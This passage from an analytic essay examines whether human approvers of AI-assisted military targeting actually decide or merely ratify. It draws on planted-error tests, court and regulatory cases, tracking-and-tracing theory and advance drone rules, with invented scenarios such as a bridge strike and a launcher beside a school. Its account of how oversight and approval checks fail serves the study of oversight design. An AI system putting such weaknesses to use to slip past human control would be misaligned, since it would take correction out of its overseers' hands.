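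A planted threat can cause real disruption when the people responding don't know it is a test, as has happened at airports. In Los Angeles in 2002, a screener mistook a projected image of a gun for a real gun, and officials partly evacuated two terminals (Los Angeles Times' *LAX Terminals Cleared; Security Test Blamed*). In Atlanta four years later, a screener saw what looked like an explosive and pressed a button that should have identified it as a test, but the button did not respond (AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown*). Staff searched the bags by hand and found nothing (Schneier 2006, *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*). Checkpoints closed for two hours, and Delta Air Lines put its own costs at more than $1.3 million.

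A failed test could be far worse in the targeting cell than at an airport. The airport tests added a false threat, so the failures led to unnecessary caution. The cell's examiner plants a false target. If an officer approves it and the block fails, a unit may bomb what the examiner knew was a water tanker.

Officers could also mistake a real case for a test. If a shift contains 24 real errors and four planted ones, an officer who assumes an error is a test will usually be wrong. Refusing is right in either case, but the officer may not bother to warn the analysts about the faulty database behind a real error. An officer might also sign a doubtful nomination, believing that nobody will actually strike the target. At a missile warning centre, mistaking a real attack for an exercise could use up the few minutes available. The safest rule is to treat every case as real until the examiner says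 otherwise.

Hidden tests can also make officers distrust the examiner, particularly if commanders use the results in appraisals. Five planted errors per officer are too few to appraise anyone anyway. Pooled results can still show the commander that the cell needs more time or better images, which gives officers a reason to accept the tests.

### Live tests, simulators and replay

The examiner does not have to use the live queue. The table compares three ways of running the test.

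| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live insertion | Officers face their usual queue, fatigue and incentives | A failed block could lead to a strike |
| Simulator | The examiner can stage rare and dangerous events safely | Officers know that it is a test |
| Replay of past cases | The errors are real ones that misled somebody | It includes only errors that someone discovered |

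*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that planted-error tests probably overstate how often reviewers catch real errors, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. The overstatement should be greatest in a simulator, where reviewers know they are being tested. Staged tests can still expose serious faults, as Patriot's operational tests did before and after the 2003 shootdowns.

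Running the same cases in a simulator and in the live queue can help explain a poor result. If officers catch 95 percent of the errors in the simulator, working at their own pace, but only 70 percent in the live queue, they can recognise most of the errors but miss more of them at work, perhaps for lack of time. If they catch 70 percent in both, they probably need better evidence or training.

Replay is useful for errors that an examiner might not think to invent. An examiner could give officers the Minab school's old database entry and access to the satellite images that contradicted it. If officers approve the strike without opening the images, the problem is their checking. If the live system would not have offered the images, the test should leave them out too, and even careful officers would probably fail. The school is now too famous for a fair test, so the examiner would need less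 familiar cases.

A cell could sensibly start with replay and simulation, and insert errors into live work only after testing the block that stops them from taking effect. Doing so is hardest to justify where approvals take effect within seconds, because nobody would have time to stop a mistake.

### What a pass leaves open

Officers who refuse nearly all the planted errors and approve the sound cases are evidently paying attention to the evidence and not simply ratifying the software's labels, at least for those types of error and under those conditions. But the examiner can score only questions with a known answer, and there is none for whether to strike a correctly labelled launcher beside a village's grain store. An officer could therefore pass every test and still accept far more harm to civilians than the commander would.

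Passing the test also doesn't show that the officer has any authority to stop a strike. The examiner blocks every planted strike, so none goes ahead whether or not the officer refuses it. If the software sends refused nominations to a colleague who signs them, the first officer could catch every error without preventing any strikes. To find out, the examiner would have to let refused nominations continue to the final block and count how many arrive with someone else's signature.

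## How have courts and regulators told a decision from a signature?

Courts usually face this question after an official has signed an order and someone harmed by it claims the official never really decided anything. A judge can't test the official by planting an error in a finished case, so the evidence must come from records, testimony and the official's powers. Lawyers worked out many of the relevant questions in disputes about cattle markets and gravel pits, decades before the same questions arose with AI.

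### The Kansas City stockyards

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture fixed the maximum rates that agents could charge for selling livestock at Kansas City. The law allowed this only after a "full hearing". The agents sued, claiming that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or arguments and knew the case only from talking to his staff. A lower court struck out the claim, but the US Supreme Court reinstated it in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) on the principle that "the one who decides must hear".

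The Secretary stated in his order that he had carefully considered the entire record. The Supreme Court refused to treat that statement as conclusive, because an official could then meet any legal condition just by claiming to have met it. It also rejected the argument that an order is sound as long as the evidence supports it. Courts defer to an official's findings because they assume the official weighed the evidence, and that assumption fails if nobody did, even when the findings are right.

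The Secretary could have an examiner take the evidence and subordinates sift and analyse it, provided that he appraised the evidence that justified his findings. He might even have assigned the whole matter to an assistant. If the Acting Secretary who heard the oral argument had also made the order, the only question would have been whether the Secretary could delegate the job. Instead, the Secretary took responsibility for the order but had allegedly heard nothing, and the Acting Secretary took no responsibility for it. The invented cell would have the same fault if an analyst studied the imagery and a colonel who saw only the label signed the strike.

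### Asking the official

When the case went back for trial, the Secretary testified that he had read parts of the roughly 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistics to get the general idea. He had read the agents' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument at home. Officials at the Bureau of Animal Industry, who had conducted the government's side of the case, drafted 180 findings, and he accepted them after changing a few rates. He called the order his "own independent reactions" to their findings.

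He changed some of the rates, so he did decide something. He came closer to ratifying the findings behind the rates, because he had seen little of the evidence that might have shown those findings were wrong. The agents' briefs gave him the opposing view, but the agents wrote the briefs before they knew what the findings would be.

In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Supreme Court invalidated the Secretary's order. The main opinion assumed that he had understood the evidence well enough, but faulted him for adopting one side's draft without letting the other side see it and reply. Five weeks later, when it refused to rehear the case, the Court put more weight on his failure to make the findings from his own consideration of the evidence. The difference matters when designing a remedy because a court can easily verify that an opponent had a chance to attack a draft, but may have to question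 an official to learn whether the official studied the evidence enough.

In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled out most such questioning. By then the Secretary had set new rates for 1933 to 1937, which would determine who received more than half a million dollars held by the lower court. That court had let the agents question him about how he reached his conclusions, how thoroughly he studied the record and how he consulted his staff. The Supreme Court held that this was improper because he was like a judge, who cannot be cross-examined about how he reached a judgment, and because courts and agencies should respect each other's independence.

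US law thus gave some officials a personal duty to consider the evidence, but made it hard to ask them whether they had done so. Apart from courtesy, one reason is that senior officials could otherwise spend much of their time in the witness box. Another is that people are often wrong about what produced their own judgments, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were. As a result, testimony like the Secretary's in the 1938 case has become rare.

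An exception applies when there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. The Supreme Court considered this exception in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), after the Secretary of Commerce decided to ask about citizenship in the census. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, but more than 12,000 pages of internal documents suggested otherwise. About a week after taking office, he had begun work on adding the question. His policy director did not know why he wanted it and saw his task as finding "the best rationale". The Justice Department's civil rights staff showed interest only after the Secretary contacted the Attorney General.

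The Supreme Court found a significant mismatch between the decision and the reason given for it. It upheld the order sending the matter back to the agency, according to a case summary by the Federalist Society, an American lawyers' association. The Secretary never had to give a deposition.

This was almost the opposite of a rubber stamp, because the Secretary had made up his mind and had even rejected his own Census Bureau's advice to rely on existing government records, a choice the Court thought reasonable. But he had not given an honest explanation for his decision. The same kind of evidence could also expose a ratification. If an officer's written reason for a strike cites a drone video that the officer never opened, the access log contradicts that reason, and no one has to ask what the officer was thinking.

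### Deciding at another's dictation

British courts do not allow an official who has discretion to let someone else dictate the decision. H Lavender and Son, a company unconnected with the Israeli targeting system Lavender, wanted to extract sand and gravel from good farmland. The local planning authority refused permission, and the company appealed to the Minister of Housing and Local Government. In his letter, the minister said his policy was not to release such land if the Minister of Agriculture objected. The Minister of Agriculture still objected, so the appeal failed.

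The High Court quashed that refusal in 1970. Mr Justice Willis accepted that the housing minister could have a policy and give his colleague's opinion great weight. But the minister had turned that opinion into a veto, so he had not taken the decision that Parliament had made him responsible for.

This rule can catch a ratification that the 1936 rule would miss. The housing minister might have read every page of the case and still let one objection settle it. Similarly, an officer might study each image for six minutes and then sign whatever the software scores above 0.9, without letting the images affect the answer.

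The rule is easy to evade, though. The minister lost because his letter said why he had refused. A more cautious minister could follow the same practice and write that he had considered all the circumstances. A challenger would then need to show from a series of cases that only the other minister's objection ever made a difference.

### Credit scores and Uber drivers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them. A company could otherwise avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve", so regulators had to say how much human involvement was enough. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result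 and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply automated profiles without influencing the outcome, the decision is still solely automated.

The guidelines cover both the conditions reviewers work under, such as their authority, and what reviewers actually do. A company that meets the conditions on paper can still fail if its reviewers never influence the outcome. Under the guidelines, organisations should also record how far people are involved and at what stage.

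The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. Whether a score legally counts as a decision is a matter of interpretation, as Baum and Laux point out. The judges held that producing one can count if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low.

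The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to seek an explanation from a bank that did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Under the same reasoning, the scoring in the invented cell would be part of the decision, however many officers signed afterwards. But "draws strongly" has no fixed threshold.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case in which Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that employees in a specialist team had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal judges thought the human involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had.

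The Uber judgment is useful mainly for how it dealt with proof. Drivers could not have known what the reviewers did, but Uber could have produced records and described the reviewers' training. It did not, and the judges counted that against it. In a dispute over a military approval, the armed forces would likewise hold nearly all the evidence.

### Oversight under the AI Act and British law

The EU's AI Act addresses the question through system design. Baum and Laux argue that the oversight in Article 14 of the Act differs structurally from the human in the loop that many lawyers think the GDPR rule requires. Article 14 requires a person who is prepared and able to correct the system, whether or not the system needs that person's consent to run.

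Article 14 will require developers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems will have to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera, two people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

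Most of these duties concern what overseers could do rather than what they do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It would therefore not cover the invented cell's software, although it could cover the same software if police used it to find suspects. Article 14 can serve as a model for a military rule, but nobody can enforce it against a targeting cell.

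In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of the GDPR rule. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, a phrase that closely resembles the one Article 36 used about weapons. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act leaves much of the phrase's meaning to be settled later, and ministers can specify by regulation which arrangements do or don't count as meaningful involvement. The Act also made automated decisions easier to use where no sensitive data is involved, as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention.

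### Three minutes per warrant

Judges also act as approvers when police ask for a search warrant, and electronic systems make it possible to measure their reviews. In *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley analysed tens of thousands of applications from Utah, where officers submit warrants online and judges read and sign them there. Judges approved about 93 percent at the first submission and about 98 percent eventually. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, reviewed and approved about one warrant in ten within a minute.

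The review times are more informative than the approval rate because they limit how much a judge could have read. At 240 words a minute, a judge can read 720 words in three minutes. That may be enough for a routine request to take blood from a suspected drunk driver, but not for a long affidavit for a phone search. An investigator would need to compare each review time with the length and difficulty of the application, and ask whether the judge had already discussed it by telephone.

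The study is a reason not to rely on the approver's status. These judges were independent of the police, had legal training and could refuse without asking anyone. An officer in the cell has less independence and often less time. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that a judge who acts as a rubber stamp for the police deserves no deference, but a defendant who sees only a signed warrant will struggle to prove that the judge did so.

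### From the courtroom to the targeting cell

The evidence that persuaded courts and regulators mostly has a counterpart in a headquarters.

| Evidence | Civilian example | Counterpart in the invented cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to the material | The Agriculture Secretary only dipped into the record | Which images the officer opened |
| Power to change the result | The GDPR guidelines require authority to do so | Whether a refusal really stops a strike |
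| Written reasons | The housing minister's letter revealed another minister's veto | The officer's reason for approving |
| Internal messages | Commerce staff were looking for a rationale | Orders to keep the queue moving |
| Competence | Uber did not explain its reviewers' qualifications | Training on the software's known errors |
| Patterns across cases | Low credit scores nearly always led to refusal | How officers treat labels with different scores |

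None of these items is conclusive alone, but they become persuasive together, for example if officers open no images, give identical reasons and sign everything above a certain score.

The legal duties are much harder to apply to a commander than the evidence is. The 1936 ruling rested on a statute that promised a full hearing, and the Supreme Court distinguished that duty from ordinary executive action. The people whom a strike may kill get no notice of it and cannot answer the evidence beforehand, so they lack the safeguard on which the 1938 case was decided. When there is time, a headquarters could only imitate that safeguard by having someone argue that the target is civilian.

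Courts also tend to avoid reviewing targeting decisions. US cruise missiles destroyed the El-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, after officials linked it to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners sued, denying the links. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed their claims without deciding whether the officials had been right, because it considered the justification for the attack a political question outside its role. Israel's Supreme Court, by contrast, held in 2006 that judges could review the policy of targeted killing, and that an independent investigation must follow each attack to examine whether the military had identified the right person.

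Military secrecy makes the Amsterdam judges' approach to proof harder to apply. Uber could have described its reviewers' training with little harm, but an army that disclosed which sensors had watched a building might help its enemy. A court that treated every refusal to disclose as proof of an empty approval would condemn some careful officers, but it could never expose a careless one if it accepted every claim of secrecy. Judges or investigators with security clearance could examine the logs in private, as the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court does with surveillance applications.

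Courts are usually reluctant to examine an official's thinking, but war crimes trials are an exception because the prosecution generally has to prove what the accused knew and intended. Such trials are rare, and they concern individual guilt more than the quality of a routine process. Military inspectors are better placed to examine that process because they can read classified logs and question officers without the limits the 1941 ruling places on courts. However, they often answer to the same leaders who set the pace of approvals.

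## Does the action follow the commander's reasons?

Courts mostly ask what an official read, knew and had the power to change. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a philosophical theory in which control depends on whether the people and machines together would have acted differently if there had been a good reason to. They proposed it because governments and campaigners were demanding meaningful human control without a detailed account of what it meant.

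The theory has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system, which includes the operators and their screens as well as the software, to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. These reasons can be goals, plans, intentions, norms or values. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

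### Responding to reasons

Both conditions come from work by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza on when people are responsible for what they do. In their account, the process that led to the action must be able to respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own.

A process responds to reasons if, in a broad enough range of situations, the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, calls these two abilities receptivity and reactivity. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see that a neighbour in the street needs help but lack the reactivity to go outside. An officer who sees only a label and a score lacks receptivity, while one whose "reject" button doesn't work lacks reactivity.

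A way of deciding is a person's own if they have taken responsibility for using it. People who knowingly settle an important question by tossing a coin are still responsible for the result. Brainwashing, by contrast, can leave someone responding to reasons that are really somebody else's.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat machines as part of the process through which people decide and act. They borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which people know something only if they would not have believed it if it were false. In their example, a television viewer sees Federer win Wimbledon, unaware that rain has stopped play and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. Federer does go on to win this year, but the viewer would have believed it even if he had lost. An officer who signs a correct nomination without looking is in much the same position.

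### Closing a bridge for two days

Suppose a commander wants to close a bridge for two days to keep enemy tanks out of a town, while killing few civilians. The software proposes destroying the bridge at three in the morning, when nobody is on it, and an approver must sign off on the plan. As things stand, the plan serves both aims. An examiner can test whether it does so only by luck by changing one fact at a time in a simulator. The table shows invented results.

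| Changed fact | What the commander's reasons require | Proposal | Approver | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refugees start crossing at night | Wait or find another method | Stays the same | Refuses | No strike |
| The enemy tanks turn back | No strike | Software withdraws it | Sees nothing | No strike |
| The commander needs the bridge for food trucks on day three | Close the bridge without destroying it | Stays the same | Signs | Aircraft destroy the bridge |
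| Snow covers the bridge | The same strike | Software withdraws it | Sees nothing | No strike, and the tanks cross |

The action is right both when refugees appear and when the tanks turn back. When refugees appear, the software's proposal does not change, so the approver is the one who prevents the strike on them. When the tanks turn back, the software changes the plan and the approver contributes nothing.

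Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to both the commander's plans and the facts on the ground. The food trucks case shows a failure to respond to the plans. The snow case shows the opposite problem, because the plan changed when it should have stayed the same. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar fault in an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs.

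This method compares what happened with what the commander would have wanted, so the commander should write down what response each change requires before seeing the results. Otherwise, the commander could easily decide afterwards that the food trucks had never mattered much.

### An approver who adds nothing

A system can meet either condition without the other.

| Tracking | Tracing | The bridge |
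| --- | --- | --- |
| Met | Met | The plan changes for the refugees and the food trucks, and the commander knows the software's limits and accepts responsibility |
| Met | Unmet | The plan changes in the same way, but the engineers leave responsibility to the commander, who overestimates the software |
| Unmet | Met | The commander knows that the software ignores later uses of the bridge, and accepts responsibility, but forgets to mention the food trucks |
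| Unmet | Unmet | Aircraft destroy a bridge that the commander needs, and nobody who accepts responsibility knew that the software ignored later uses |

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a case of split knowledge like the one in the second row. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use. The commander accepts that responsibility but has too little training to know the limits. No one person understands both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use, so the system fails the tracing condition even though nobody intends to misuse it.

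The table omits the approver because the approver may make no difference. If the software and the commander's staff revise the plan whenever they should, an officer who ratifies every proposal will approve the right plan each time, and the system will meet both conditions. The 2018 paper allows this, since a system need not follow its operator's reasons if it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of others, such as designers or legislators.

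An approver can also weaken tracking by making a real decision. Suppose an officer studies the bridge plan carefully and refuses it because he thinks the town isn't worth defending. His own assessment determined the outcome, but the action no longer follows the commander's reasons. Tracking is therefore a poor test of whether the approver decided. The same experiment can still test this if the examiner records the proposal, the approval and the action separately.

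### Measuring the conditions

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) turn the conditions into criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees. This makes it possible to compare different systems, or one system before and after a change.

In an invented trial, an examiner runs 40 versions of the bridge case. The software's proposal fits the commander's reasons in 30. The approver corrects six of the ten bad proposals and spoils two of the good ones, so the final action fits in 34 versions, or 85 percent. A second headquarters has better software, whose proposals fit in 34 versions, and an approver who signs everything. Both score 85 percent for tracking, but only the first approver decides anything. The scores also depend on which facts the examiner chose to change. If the 40 versions differed only in the weather, they would reveal little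 about whether the action responds to facts about civilians.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also rank reasons by how close they are to the behaviour they influence, on a scale they developed for cars that can drive themselves part of the time. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, distinguishes operational reasons such as steering, tactical ones such as overtaking, strategic ones such as going home, and moral ones such as respecting regulations. In the bridge example, the closest reason might be to hit the central span, a more distant one might be to keep tanks out of the town for two days, and one of the most distant might be to spare civilians.

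According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a system can follow near reasons perfectly and still fail to follow distant ones, such as plans, commitments and values. A strike fails in this way if it hits exactly the right bridge span but food trucks then can't cross. The risk seems greatest for reasons that nobody enters into the software, and an approver who knows only the aim point can't catch the failure. Distant reasons can matter more than near ones. Sparing civilians, for example, is far from the aim point on the scale but may be the best reason to cancel the strike.

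Researchers have begun to measure control in driving. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares two ways of sharing control with a car, using behavioural measurements, questionnaires and participants' comments. The combination is useful because a driver may feel in control of a car that is not following the driver's reasons. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, treats meaningful control as a principle to guide design rather than a state engineers can finally reach. For weapons, *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* divides control into awareness, the choice of weapon and how to use it, control of the context, predictability and accountability.

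Tracing can also be scored, but averages would be misleading. Suppose an assessor rates three people from 1 to 5 on each kind of understanding.

| Person | Understands the system and its effects | Recognises own responsibility | Lower of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Commander | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Approver | 3 | 2 | 2 |

For each kind of understanding, someone in the group scores 5, but tracing requires one person to have both kinds. The assessor should take each person's lower score and use the highest of these as the tracing score, which here is 2. Training that raised the commander's understanding of the system to 4 would raise the tracing score to 4, but teaching the engineer more about the software would not change it.

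### What one overseer needs

The approver gets more attention from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, who ask what makes a person effective at overseeing a system. They give four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can really change the system or its effects. A broken stop button offers only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
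- **Self-control:** the overseer can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Lack of sleep can prevent this, as can a job so dull that anyone's attention would wander.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk and is willing to make the effort.

According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and one who also has fitting intentions is effective. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting.

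The fourth condition concerns intentions, which the tests of time, understanding and refusal leave out. The officer who signs everything could pass all three tests and still not care to look. He is responsible for the result but isn't an effective overseer. Since nobody can observe intentions directly, an examiner would have to infer them from behaviour, such as whether the officer opens the imagery when he has time.

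Intentions also depend on the job. Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflicts, in which a person must reduce a risk while pursuing a goal that conflicts with doing so. An approver whose superiors count completed strikes has such a conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and theories of work, suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely, although designers can't stop someone who means to do harm.

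Taking away a real choice may also weaken the sense of responsibility that tracing requires. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one. These results describe feelings, and an officer can be responsible without feeling responsible. But if a headquarters gives its approvers only pseudo-options, fewer of them could take the outcome seriously.

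The four conditions come closer than tracking and tracing to describing an approver who decides, but, like the tests of time and refusal, they can't prove that a particular approval was a decision.

### Whose reasons, and how to rank them

The definition of tracking doesn't specify whose reasons the system should follow. So if a commander seeks an advantage by knowingly using a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, the attack meets both conditions for meaningful control, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this uncomfortable result, and regard meaningful control as necessary but not sufficient for acceptable conduct.

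*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that a system must track normative reasons, meaning considerations that really count in favour of an action, rather than whatever motivates a person. If the commander wanted to destroy the bridge out of revenge, a plan that served this wish would not be under meaningful control.

Many versions of consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, hold that good reasons are the same for everyone. The paper also argues that this view is incompatible with using tracking to work out who is responsible. A system that followed such reasons would presumably follow everyone's equally, so tracking could not single out the commander.

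Normative reasons are the better standard for judging whether the strike was acceptable. But an investigator who wants to know whether the commander's wishes made any difference has to start with the reasons the commander actually had, including bad ones.

Kozlovski explains that tracking requires a system to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the result, but the reasons may also conflict and not favour a single best action. Suppose destroying the bridge has a 95 percent chance of stopping the tanks and would kill three civilians on average, while cratering the road to it has an 80 percent chance and would kill one. Destroying the bridge raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points but would kill two more civilians. It ranks higher only if the commander would accept one more death for a gain of 7.5 points.

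Software that ranks the two plans has to use some such exchange rate, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Conscientious commanders could disagree about the rate, and there may be no correct one, so an examiner should not mark an officer wrong for choosing either plan. This is another reason for the software to show more than one plan, since a single top-ranked proposal would hide the most important judgment in the case.

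### Responsibility at a distance

Tracing does not require the responsible person to be present at the strike. A drunk driver may be unable to make choices at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to groups, so a designer, or a commander who set the rules last week, could satisfy the condition.

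This is reasonable for responsibility, but it means tracing is weak evidence about an approval. An engineer may understand the software's error rates and accept blame for them without knowing that refugees are on the bridge tonight. Kozlovski adds that the theory deliberately leaves "understanding" vague, so it could mean knowing how the system usually behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner workings. Being "in the position to understand" is also enough, so a commander who had the test report but never read it might satisfy tracing.

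Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not think commanders satisfy tracing just because procedures make them responsible. They cite a former war crimes prosecutor, Dan Saxon, who listed what a general would need to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether enemies could take it over and whether staff could switch it off at once. They doubt commanders can properly assess all this without better training.

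### Extending or offloading the will

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks that tracking requires too much of machines. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood 2026, first published online in 2025) gives the example of a thermostat. It keeps an office at the temperature its owner chose, but it can't detect that a visitor has a medical condition and needs a warmer room. If the owner forgets to turn it up, the owner has been careless but has not lost control of the thermostat.

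Part of this disagreement is about what counts as the system. The thermostat does what its owner set it to do, but the owner and thermostat together fail to respond to the visitor's illness. Similarly, the commander controls the software but forgets the food trucks, so the strike doesn't follow the commander's reasons. Wood's description is better for deciding whether the tool worked, while tracking helps more in finding out why the headquarters destroyed a bridge it needed.

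Wood distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people offload their will. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to destroy tanks. The commander knows that it sometimes mistakes bulldozers for tanks, so he or she keeps it away from farmland or uses it only at night. Although nobody can recall the weapon, Wood argues that when used this way it extends the commander's will. But officers who defer to a decision support system's recommendations may offload their will to it, even when humans approve every strike.

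This reverses the usual assumption that requiring a signature gives people more control. Wood's contrast fits the officer who signs everything, but it depends on how people use the two kinds of system. His argument for autonomous weapons assumes competent users acting in good faith, while his warning about decision support concerns users who defer to it. The contrast would not hold for a commander who carelessly launched an autonomous weapon on the manufacturer's default settings, or for an approver who checked recommendations and rejected bad ones. Wood accepts that design and training affect whether decision support improves or replaces an officer's judgment.

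In the bridge case, the commander chose the aim, and the method came from the software. The plan extends the commander's will if the commander checked that destruction served the aim and would have rejected it otherwise. If the commander accepted destruction only because the software recommended it, the aim was still the commander's, but the commander left the choice of how much to destroy to the software.

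## Can judgment be exercised in advance, through design and doctrine?

Wood's commander, who keeps an autonomous weapon away from farmland, makes a judgment before the weapon finds anything to attack. This is an upstream judgment, a choice people make before an operation, in design, testing, doctrine or rules of engagement. Upstream judgments cover a class of cases, such as every tank-shaped object in a stretch of desert at night. An approver who looks at one vehicle judges a single case, and may know things about it that the rule's writers could not have known.

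Armies have long relied on judgment exercised both in advance and in the moment. Rules of engagement tell soldiers when they may fire, and a soldier then decides whether the rules cover the person in front of them. It is unclear whether the judgment made in advance is enough when software applies the rules and no human checks each target.

### A two-hour rule

Suppose enemy launchers in a valley are shelling a town at night. The commander wants to send armed drones, which will probably lose radio contact behind the hills. The commander spends two days writing a rule with a lawyer, an intelligence officer, an engineer and a tester. Between 02:00 and 04:00, the drones may attack any vehicle in a marked area that their software identifies as a launcher, if the score is at least 0.95. They must hold fire if their sensors detect more than five people within 50 metres of the vehicle, since a launcher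 crew should have no more than five members.

Each number reflects a judgment. The tester found that the software rarely mistakes a tanker for a launcher when the score is above 0.95. The rule ends at 04:00 because farmers start work at 05:00. The intelligence officer reports that everyone has left the only village in the area.

Shortly after midnight, a flood in the next valley drives 40 people into the village school. At 03:10 a launcher stops beside the school. The software labels the vehicle correctly, with a score of 0.97. The sensors can't see through the school's roof, so they detect only three people, and a drone attacks.

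The drone followed the rule exactly, yet all five people who wrote it would have refused this strike. They had discussed civilians at length but assumed the village was empty, and the rule included no check of that assumption. The hour, the place, the label or the number of people outdoors could each have stopped the attack, but the presence of families indoors could not. The five had decided in advance that a correctly labelled launcher in that area was worth attacking, but nobody had decided to attack one beside an occupied school.

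### More time and wider expertise

The first argument for exercising judgment in advance is that it allows more time. The five authors had 80 working hours between them, or more than 13 hours per strike if the rule leads to six strikes. An approver in the invented targeting cell has six minutes. The authors could also question an engineer and a lawyer, run the rule in a simulator and rewrite it, none of which an officer could do at 03:10. The rule's limits also hold at machine speed. A drone can check the area's boundary many times a second, and it won't extend the deadline at 03:59 because a good target has just appeared. But the comparison overstates the rule's advantage, since the authors spent none of those 80 hours on the launcher beside the school.

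*Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), by Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University, argues that human approval at the end of the process comes too late. By then, software may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets, and asking a human to approve every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. Annett and Giordano would instead build the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights, an approach they call Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm.

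They describe a system's behaviour as a spectrum of frequencies, *A*(*f*). The low frequencies are things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and the high frequencies are quick reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, *W*(*f*), strengthens or weakens each part, and the result, *S*(*f*), is what the system does. If the weights multiply the behaviour, as in an audio equaliser, a reaction of strength 10 with a weight of 0.3 comes out at 3. In the valley, the weights might preserve the aim of protecting the town while damping the drones' tendency to chase launchers.

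So far this is more of an analogy than a method. The article reports no trial and works through no example, and it uses *S*(*f*) for the system's behaviour in the text but for supervisory constraints in the figure. A deeper problem is that how fast a fact changes is a poor guide to how much it matters. Forty people can enter a school in minutes, and weights that make the drones less responsive to sudden changes could make them less responsive to that one too. Someone would have to specify which sudden changes matter, and the people who wrote the two-hour rule failed to do that.

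An earlier version of the proposal, published a week before in *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), leaves more for people to do during an operation. It includes mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds, logs that auditors can examine, and deeper human involvement when the risk is high. A checkpoint for any launcher near a building would have referred the school case to an officer, provided the drone still had a radio link.

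### Directives borrowed from medicine

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, starts from the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. An advance control directive would do something similar for an autonomous system that has to act when people can't intervene. The commander would prepare it with lawyers, technical experts and simulation specialists. In simulation, they would slow down fast operations, such as cyber defence, to examine each choice, and speed up slow ones, such as long undersea patrols, to keep people attentive.

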